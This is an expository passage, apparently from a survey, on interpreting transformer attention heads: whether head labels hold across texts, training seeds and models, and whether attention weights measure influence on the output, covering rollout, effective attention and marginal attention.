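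*Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) proposes a quantity that is easier to measure, the number of independent directions in which the token vectors vary. If there are k such directions, about k heads should do nearly as well as many more. The paper calls this reasoning "an analogy, not a derivation", because nothing ties a head to a single direction and deeper layers receive transformed vectors. *DDCL-INCRT* (2026) makes the stronger claim that most heads are dispensable as a mathematical consequence of the architecture. Part of its argument treats the feed-forward block as a fixed random basis that discards directional information from attention. Feed-forward weights are learned, so this premise needs testing in trained models before the conclusion can apply to them.

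## Checking a reading on other text, training runs and models

The heads that a model can lose without harm differ from one benchmark to the next, and the labels researchers give to heads may also hold only for the text used to test them. For example, researchers studying how a model answers multiple-choice questions run it on such questions, find a head that matters for the answer, and name the head after that job. The name may be accurate for those questions, but they are a tiny part of the text the model processes, and testing on them alone can't show what the head does on other text.

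A label may also apply to only one training run. Each run starts from random weights, so a second run with the same design and data could produce different heads.

### A head with three behaviours

HeadVis is an Anthropic tool for browsing a head's attention across a broad sample of text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to study heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, including some that earlier work on narrow tasks had labelled.

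Earlier work had described one early-layer head as measuring line width. It attends from one newline to a previous one and, together with character-counting heads in the layer before, computes how long the current line is. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the pieces of split numbers and long words. Claude's tokeniser splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" back to "interpret". These three behaviours, on newlines, numbers and long words, accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues browsed.

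To check that the three behaviours differ inside the head as well as in the text, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They treat this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, since directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention scores. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and together reproduce the original head's output.

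A head can combine unrelated behaviours because its output has many dimensions. It can write information about years in one direction and about words in another, and later layers can read each separately. A single neuron in a feed-forward block writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

We can know that a behaviour exists without knowing its rule. When Luger and colleagues tested years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head that links the halves of a year attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples had suggested that it does this for any year from 1000 to 1999, and neither the attention maps nor the team's analysis of individual examples had revealed the limit.

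### A label that is too narrow

A head that is active outside the task it was first studied on may still have a single function. An earlier study found an "answer selection" head that attends to the correct option in a multiple-choice question and copies its label. When Luger and colleagues looked at the text on which this head was most active, none of the top examples were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text, and in a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it attended to content the model had marked as relevant, and copied that content when the model was about to repeat it.

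The clusters that had separated the line-width head's behaviours did not appear here. Luger and colleagues therefore turned to features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained dictionary links to something describable, such as "correct answer". Different features were active in the three settings, which could mean that the head has many behaviours with a common template. But the head's key matrix moved features for different kinds of relevant content close together, although they were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so they can produce similar attention scores. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature after this transformation were all about years.

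Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one broad behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text.

Induction heads in the middle layers can also respond to more than exact repeats of a token. One attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". It matches the sound instead of the token, then makes a line break more likely, just as an ordinary induction head copies the token it attends to. An induction score that counts only exact repeats misses this.

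### Why "Ivory" attends to "a"

Attention maps can also look disordered even when a head follows a fairly clear rule. In one middle-layer head, the tokens most strongly attended from and to were mostly places, with some names of people and teams. The examples showed no obvious relation between these tokens. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

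Luger and colleagues suspected that the head favours items that don't belong together. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five listed cities are in one country when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head ignored which country a city belongs to, the foreign city would get the most attention about 20% of the time.

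The head's queries and keys explain how this happens. After subtracting the averages, Luger and colleagues found that a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a positive similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices make a positive similarity negative. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities but not that of the foreign city, which therefore has the highest score. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

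Many examples from ordinary text still didn't seem to fit the rule. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its weight at "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", even though "a" has no nationality.

The later head attends to "a" because an earlier head writes features for Zambia into the residual stream there. The passage had mentioned "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and the earlier head attends from "a" back to that word. When the later head computes its keys, the vector at "a" therefore contains information about Zambia as well as about the article itself. The query contains information about Ivory Coast, and the later head attends to this kind of mismatch between query and key.

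To test this, Luger and colleagues changed the country and left the rest of the passage alone:

| Country or city in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

Replacing Ivory Coast with a typical African country accounts for most of the fall from 0.87 to 0.08. The last row shows that this swap lowers the weight by 0.60, to 0.27, so only the further drop to 0.08 is specific to Zambia. The swaps therefore support same-set suppression but don't explain why "Ivory" attends so strongly to "a". Switching off the earlier head and measuring the weight again would test the rest of the account.

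The feature names should also be treated with some caution. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained feature dictionaries on the same model and data, varying only the random starting weights. Two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two smaller ones for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Luger and colleagues used a different kind of dictionary, so these figures may not apply to theirs, but "Zambian features" could still be one of several workable descriptions. The swaps are better evidence because they don't depend on the dictionary.

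Luger and colleagues could not sort this head's examples cleanly, even using the rule. Some examples did not involve places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region. They think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

### Training the same model again

These case studies all concern one trained model. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues ask whether a second training run would produce the same heads. They tested 26 decoder designs, which varied in the number of layers (2, 4, 8 or 12), heads per layer, training algorithm, and whether they had feed-forward blocks. They trained each design with up to 8 layers 50 times, changing only the random seed, and each of the two 12-layer designs 5 times.

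A head in one run has no designated partner in another, so they looked for the best match. They compared the head's attention maps with those of every head in the same layer of the other run, using cosine similarity averaged over a set of prompts. They took the highest of these averages and repeated the search for all other runs. With N runs, the stability of head h in run m is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\bigl(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\bigr)$$

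where P is the set of prompts and j runs over the heads in the same layer of run n. If a head's best matches in two other runs have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7, its stability is 0.8.

In a design with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5, and it rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was widest in the 8- and 12-layer designs, where the least stable layer was around the middle. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern. Most heads still had their best match at the same or a similar depth, though the best matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

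Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to other heads in their own layer. The two findings are related. If all the heads in a layer have nearly the same map, each is easy to match closely with a head in another run, whereas a head with an unusual map has a close match only if the other run produced a similarly unusual head. A stability of 1.0 in the first layer could therefore mean that its heads are reproducible, interchangeable, or both.

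Prompt length also affects the score. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. Some of the fall would occur even without this, because the early rows of a decoder's map leave little room for heads to differ, and they make up more of the map when the prompt is short. For example, if one decoder head attends only to the current token and another spreads its weight evenly, their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt, although neither head has changed its behaviour. Comparing layers on the same prompts is therefore safer than relying on any single value.

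Bali and colleagues ablated heads and measured the change in perplexity to see whether the unstable heads matter. In deeper layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important than other heads in the same layer, though the correlations within layers were small and noisy. If this pattern holds more widely, it would be harder to generalise from one model, because some of the most important heads would be among the hardest to find again in another.

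Weight decay made heads more reproducible. Bali and colleagues had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so they compared Adam, a standard training algorithm, with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without feed-forward blocks, but had little effect on the 2- and 4-layer models with feed-forward blocks. Perplexity hardly changed, so two training methods can produce equally good models whose heads differ in reproducibility. Some of the gain may come from broader attention. Smaller queries produce smaller differences between scores, which spreads the attention weights more evenly, and two maps with evenly spread weights resemble each other whatever the heads do.

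Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable across training runs than the heads that write to it, which would help explain how models with different heads can make similar predictions. But they measured the stream with centred kernel alignment, which is unaffected by rotations of the vectors, and the heads with cosine similarity, so we can't compare the two sets of scores directly.

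The models had between 7 and 124 million parameters, far fewer than today's language models, and the largest had the fewest runs. The study compares only attention maps, so even perfect stability would not establish that a function recurs.

*Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* compared training runs of larger, video-generating models and found a similar result. Two runs of a model with 760 million parameters had 5 specialised heads at the same layer and head number, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. The agreement came from the first layer, which repeatedly contained specialised heads. Within that layer, the specialised heads matched no more often than expected by chance.

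### Whether heads correspond across models

A head's number is unrelated to its function. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping heads 2 and 7, along with their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. Trott concludes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that there is basically no reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in another copy of a model.

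*LEMON* (2026) compares two models, each with 32 layers of 32 heads, on an attention score used to detect hallucinations, or made-up statements. On the same hallucinated token, both models showed a clear signal, but in different heads, and the correlation between the scores of heads with the same layer and number was 0.04. Head numbering is arbitrary, so the correlation would be this low even if every head in one model had an exact counterpart in the other.

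Researchers therefore need another way to decide whether two heads correspond. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes five possible criteria: the heads meet the same functional test, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with other components in the same way, or have similar weights. The paper tests previous-token heads in four models from Pythia, a family of open decoders, using several training seeds for each. The heads developed similarly across seeds, but their positions were less consistent.

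Some heads seem to recur in nearly the same place across models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "universal" heads in Llama models and two Qwen models, typically among the last heads of the first or second layer. Removing them harms performance on many tasks and often makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. One of them, in Llama 3.1 8B, attends overwhelmingly to the start token. The similar head numbers are surprising if numbering is arbitrary. Shared ancestry could explain them within a family, since a model made by pruning or fine-tuning another would normally keep the order of its heads. It is a less obvious explanation for the similarity between Llama and Qwen.

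*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a task depends on the same type of head in different models. It compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates only some of its feed-forward parts for each token, so that all three use about a billion parameters per token. For each of four tasks, Xu selected heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random heads in the same layers.

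One task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". All three models preferred the right name to the wrong one on nearly every prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after Xu removed each type of head:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
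| Attend to the name that should come next | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name slightly improved accuracy. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer, so attention to the name reflects the answer instead of producing it. But the heads still matter when others are missing. Accuracy fell by 53 points when he removed them along with the heads that attend to the repeated name, compared with 33 when he removed only the second group. Removing both groups also made the model favour the wrong name.

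Xu reports that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with a comparable effect. Whether this holds depends on what counts as comparable. On a task that asks which city a person lives in, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered performance by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE. The results better support the weaker claim that the type of head behind an ability often differs between models.

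Xu tested one trained copy of each model, so he can't tell whether the differences come from the design, the data or the random seed. In his earlier experiment with a 51-million-parameter model, which heads acted as induction heads varied across six training runs, and this gives reason to suspect the seed.

In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied retrieval heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using eight tasks that involve finding facts in company filings. Within a model, removing the heads that ranked highest for one task tended to harm the other tasks too. But removing the heads selected with a given task was not consistently destructive across models.

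Kinds of attention may recur across models more reliably than their effects do. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) ranked heads in 17 models by separate scores for novelty and repetition, then compared the top 1% on each score with human gaze. After adjustment for the average attention at each position, the novelty heads correlated positively with gaze (0.37) and the repetition heads negatively (−0.29). The signs were the same in every model. Some similarity between models is expected, because the paper used the same scores to choose the heads in each one.

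In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) describe a per-head attention profile that is stable across documents but differs between architectures. They state that specific heads generally can't be identified across models, and cite two studies, one by Xu and one by Paulo and Belrose. Only Xu's study supports this claim directly, because Paulo and Belrose compared feature dictionaries, not attention heads.

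### What to ask before accepting a label

Readers need to know how researchers found a head and whether a different search would have found it too. Repeating the search on more of the same data is a weak check, because a ranking of heads can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on how researchers set up the search. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) looked for the 100 heads most involved in reading images in one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Searches on two random halves of the same data had 96 to 99 heads in common. Changing the set of images left a median of 84 in common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the positions from which the researchers read the attention left 49.

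A label should also predict where the head will not attend. Browsing examples in which a head is active tends to confirm whatever rule the researcher has in mind. The sweep through the years and the sentences with one foreign city were more informative because they could have shown that the rule was wrong.

When a label is based on ablation, comparing the selected heads with one random set is not enough. On a task about continuing sequences such as the days of the week, the heads Xu selected in OLMo were all in the first layer. Removing them lowered performance by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer lowered it by 58 points on average. In Pythia, the effect of removing random sets on this task ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, so a single random set could have made the selected heads look either essential or useless.

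Accuracy alone can miss an effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged, but the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Ablating heads one at a time as well as in groups also helps. In Pythia, Xu selected five heads by their attention to the city that the task asks for, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Each head also harmed performance on the task on its own, and four of the five were mainly attention sinks. When Xu excluded sinks from the search, the selected group did help Pythia. The same filter failed in OLMo, where three of the heads that supported the task were sinks.

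Evidence that a head matters for one prompt may not carry over to another. Quirke (2026) notes in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that researchers often assign a role to a component when removing it harms performance on a task, its activation encodes information about the task, and restoring the activation restores performance. A head can pass all three tests and still fail a fourth, in which researchers move its activation into another prompt and check whether it has the same effect there.

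A claim about a type of model should be checked on several training runs, because a label based on one run applies only to that set of trained weights. Findings that a model lacks a type of head should be retested too. *Inherited Heads* re-examined a report that Bunny, a model for images and text, has no heads through which researchers can steer it to a chosen panel of a six-panel picture. In the original test, steering succeeded 8.3% of the time, below the 16.7% expected by chance. In the new tests, it succeeded 37% to 46% of the time, depending on the panel layout and the score used to choose the heads.

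## Whether attention weight measures influence on the output

People often highlight the words that received the most attention weight and present them as the reasons for a model's prediction. This assumes that a token with more weight has more influence on the output. Researchers have debated this assumption since 2019, at first using models that were not transformers.

### The 2019 experiments

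Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time in each direction while keeping a running memory. They produce one vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the classifier receives only the weighted sum. This looks like a favourable case for treating weight as importance, because there is only one set of weights and no residual stream to carry information around the attention layer.

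According to Jain and Wallace, attention weights that explain a prediction should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

The first test used gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Rankings were compared by Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ranges in the table cover the averages for the different predicted classes.

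| Task | Recurrent, gradients (τ) | Recurrent, leave-one-out (τ) | Averaging encoder, gradients (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence inference | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

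A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On most tasks, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed considerably better with each other than with attention. The last column comes from a simpler model in which each state depends on a single word. Agreement is much higher there, so part of the disagreement comes from the recurrent encoder, whose state at "film" also contains information about the surrounding words.

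For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times. Many predictions barely changed, even where one word had received most of the weight. On classification tasks, they then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but both gave a predicted score of 0.01. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception. They seem to depend on a few words in the notes, and moving weight away from those words changed the prediction.

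Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer by their influence on the output, whatever those vectors contain. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the classifier again. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes, and some had a final attention layer over sentences.

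In recurrent models of this kind, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. In another 8% to 12%, removing the highest-weight sentence changed the class but removing the random one did not.

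Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, then did the same in order of gradient. In every model with an encoder, the number of texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the averaging model. Kadem and Zheng write that removing low-attention tokens in Serrano and Smith's study sometimes caused catastrophic failures. Serrano and Smith themselves draw the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

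### The reply to Jain and Wallace

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the weak correlations but dispute Jain and Wallace's test with alternative weights. A trained component computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace replaced them separately for each text and didn't show that any model would produce the replacements. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of 179 weights give the same prediction.

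They first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted every token equally. The F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. They dropped both tasks, because changing the weights of a model that doesn't need them reveals little. The score fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next they successfully trained a complete model to match the original's predictions while attending differently. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. The new weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text, but a trained model produced them.

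To test whether the original weights were still better in some sense, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word separately, and trained it on the same tasks:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes (F1) | Anaemia (F1) | Sentences from film reviews (F1) | IMDb (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
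| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, while the alternative weights did worse than even weights on both film tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter used alternative models they had pushed further from the original, with divergences of about 0.6, so the less extreme IMDb model might have done better. The test measures whether the weights pick out words useful for the task, but the LSTM itself could still have relied on other words.

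The two sides partly wanted different things from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader, and a faithful one describes what the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as one possible explanation among several, but concede that their results should make anyone who wants a single faithful explanation cautious.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) suggests why attention weights can be changed with little effect on the output. If an LSTM's hidden states are all similar, every weighted average of them is similar too. When the researchers trained LSTMs to keep their states distinct, shuffling the weights changed the outputs significantly. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Bastings and Filippova question why anyone should defend attention as a measure of importance when gradients and related measures already estimate it.

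None of the three 2019 papers tested a transformer. Wiegreffe and Pinter used only recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and Jain and Wallace's main conclusions concern the same kind of model. Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional encoders and models without an encoder. Some of their models had two attention layers, and in those they examined the last one. They note that multi-head attention may behave differently. In a transformer, one head's weights are even weaker evidence of what determined the output, because the output also depends on hundreds of other heads, the feed-forward networks and the residual stream.

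### Different weights, same output

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of this dispute argued mainly from experiments. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) answers part of the question mathematically for transformers, proving that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output when the text is long enough.

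Suppose a position attends to four tokens whose vectors, after the output projection, are those in the second column:

| Token | Transformed vector | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Third | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fourth | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both sets of weights sum to 1 and give the output (0.9, 0.9). The fourth vector lies halfway between the second and third, so moving equal weight from those two to the fourth doesn't change the output. Someone judging the fourth token's importance by its weight would call it unimportant under weights A but decisive under weights B.

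Long texts always offer such exchanges. Let the rows of a matrix F be the transformed vectors of the n tokens that a position can see, and let a be its weights. A change c leaves the output and the sum of the weights as they were if

$$c\,F = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j} c_j = 0$$

Every row of F comes from a value vector with d_v entries, so F has at most d_v independent columns. The two conditions therefore give at most d_v + 1 independent equations in n unknowns, which leaves at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so on a text of 128 tokens, every position in every head has at least 63 such directions.

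This counts all weights that would give the same output, including some the head may be unable to produce. The head computes its weights from queries and keys, and *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) requires the alternative weights to be obtainable from them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection about LSTMs.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. What remains, the effective attention, is

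$$a_{\text{eff}} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{N}(a)$$

where N contains every vector c with cF = 0. In the example, weights A and B both reduce to (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). The first token, whose vector is zero, drops out, and the two readings now agree. The result no longer sums to 1, and in other cases some entries are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a proper distribution.

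On the Wikipedia texts from the 2019 study of BERT, effective attention became less similar to raw attention as texts got longer. Effective attention also lacked the peak on separator tokens that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers, which fits the finding that these tokens contribute little when researchers weight attention by value norm.

But two sets of weights can give the same output and still respond differently to a change in the text. Suppose an edit moves the fourth token's vector from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) without changing the weights. The output moves by 0.01 with weights A and by 0.09 with weights B. Effective attention, calculated before the edit, assigns the fourth token 0.3 in both cases. The proof therefore shows that we can't recover the weights from the output, but not that the weights are unrelated to influence, if influence means how far the output moves when an input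 changes.

### Following attention through the layers

An attention weight in a deep layer applies to a position whose vector already mixes many tokens. Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT using gradients. They found that a position's own token contributed a smaller share of its vector with every layer, although it usually remained the largest single contributor. We therefore have to combine the weights of all layers to estimate how much an input token contributes to the output.

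Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, do this with attention rollout. The usual version averages the attention maps of all heads in each layer l and mixes the result equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for what the residual stream carries forward at each position. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

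The entry in row i, column j of R estimates how much of input token j reaches position i after all L layers. Suppose a decoder reads two tokens, and in every layer the second position gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to itself. After mixing with the identity, these weights become 0.4 and 0.6. After two layers, rollout assigns 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the second position to the second token and the other 0.64 to the first.

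After 12 layers, rollout attributes only 0.002 of the second position to the second token. If the first token is an attention sink with value vectors near zero, this figure is far too low, since nearly everything at the second position still comes from the second token. Rollout treats the attention weights as the proportions in which tokens mix. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, and its equal split between attention and the residual stream is a convention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the method as a description of propagation through attention, and warns that it doesn't track how the hidden states evolve.

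Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes the largest flow from each input token to a position. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout. According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), both methods agree better with gradient-based importance than raw attention does.

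Rollout also does not depend on the model's prediction, so it gives the same map for an image whichever class scores highest (*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, 2026). *GMAR* (2025) tries to improve rollout for image models by weighting the heads according to gradients instead of averaging them equally.

Rollout has done poorly on models that generate text. *AtMan* (2023) introduces a method that changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, this method scored 73.7 for average precision in finding the relevant text, and rollout scored 23.1. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the competing method, and rollout had to be adapted from encoder classifiers to decoders, but the gap is large.

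### Marginal attention across 67 models

Maiorca and colleagues sum attention over layers instead of multiplying it. They define the marginal attention of head h to token j as the average weight the token receives from that head, times the norm of what the head would write from it:

$$m^{h}_{j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{h}_{ij}\,\lVert f^{h}(x_j)\rVert$$

Here T is the number of tokens and f^h(x_j) is token j's value vector in head h after the output projection. For each text, this gives a table with one row per head and one column per token. Adding up the columns gives a per-token profile, and adding up the rows gives a per-head profile:

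$$a_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{h} m^{h}_{j}, \qquad p_h = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{j} m^{h}_{j}$$

where Z is the total of the table, so each profile sums to 1. The researchers average p_h over texts.

The researchers ran 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters on 850 documents of 17 kinds. Because tokenisers differ between models, the researchers gave each character the value of the token that contains it. They then removed any trend that depended only on position in the text and compared the profiles by rank correlation.

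Each model's per-token profile agreed with the average profile of the other 66 models at 0.87. Two single models agreed less closely, at 0.76, because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual models. When the average profile came from a different document, agreement fell to 0.02, so the profile depends on the text. Punctuation doesn't explain the agreement, since deleting punctuation and spaces raised it slightly. Agreement was lower, at 0.61, on artificial texts such as one sentence repeated or random strings of DNA letters.

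The per-head profile showed the opposite pattern, varying more between models than between sets of documents. Agreement was 0.99 between profiles from two halves of the documents in a single model, but only 0.37 between models with different architectures. Both figures compare averages over ten bands of depth, because individual heads in one model don't correspond to heads in another. When heads were compared individually within one model, the profile of a single document agreed with the average of the others at 0.95.

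This profile reflects the size of a head's output more than where the head attends. A head's weights sum to 1 at every position, so without the norms every head would have the same share. Maiorca and colleagues approximated the norms for this comparison by giving all heads in a layer the same mean value norm. When they used the exact norm of each head's output, the two figures remained similar, at 0.99 and 0.44.

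### What the Jacobian adds

The input-output Jacobian is the table of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs. For each pair of positions, a block J_ij describes how the scores of all possible next tokens at position i respond when the input vector at position j is nudged. Maiorca and colleagues define the influence of token j as the total size of its blocks, divided by the total for all tokens:

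$$g_j = \frac{\sum_{i \ge j}\lVert J_{ij}\rVert_F}{\sum_{k}\sum_{i \ge k}\lVert J_{ik}\rVert_F}$$

where the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a block's squared entries. Unlike attention, this covers the whole computation, including value vectors, feed-forward networks and indirect routes through other tokens.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rank correlation between a token's influence and its marginal attention averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. With attention weights without the norms, it was 0.534. Across two different documents, it was 0.022.

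A short calculation shows why the two should be related. In a single attention layer with fixed weights, head h contributes the following to the block for positions i and j:

$$J^{h}_{ij} = A^{h}_{ij}\,W^{h}_{V} W^{h}_{O}$$

Applying this to the token's own vector x_j gives a result whose norm is A_ij times the norm of f^h(x_j), which is the term that marginal attention sums over heads. Influence is instead the norm of the heads' summed contributions, so the two measures differ if heads write in opposing directions and cancel. In the four trained models that Maiorca and colleagues checked, the norm of the sum was at most 17% below what perpendicular contributions would give, so cancellation was limited. For several layers, the argument must also assume that indirect routes matter little or spread evenly over tokens, which the paper supports only informally.

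The 0.635 that Maiorca and colleagues report is closer to the 2019 results than it looks, because it is a Spearman correlation, which usually comes out higher than Kendall's τ for the same data. If the two quantities had a joint normal distribution, 0.635 would correspond to a τ of about 0.45, and 0.534 to about 0.37. Jain and Wallace found 0.37 for film reviews and 0.38 to 0.47 for diabetes, and called such correlations weak. The models and measures are too different for a precise comparison, but the disagreement seems to be more about how strong a relation should be before we call attention informative than about how strong it is.

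Jain and Wallace's question was also more specific, because they asked which words led to one prediction. The 2026 influence measure from Maiorca and colleagues adds up a token's effects on all possible next tokens at all later positions, so a token can rank high without having made any particular word in the model's output more likely.

### A profile without attention heads

Maiorca and colleagues prove a theorem about influence to explain why models agree on the per-token profile. If two models respond smoothly to small changes and make nearly the same predictions, including on slightly altered inputs, then their influence profiles must be close. The theorem also assumes that each prediction depends on the token just before it and that dependence fades with distance. It does not cover attention, which enters the argument only through the measured correlation.

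Evidence from training fits this account. At the start of training, Pythia-410M's per-token profile had near-zero agreement with the profiles of four other trained models. Agreement rose only once the model predicted text better than simple token-pair statistics did, and it reached 0.84 by the end of training.

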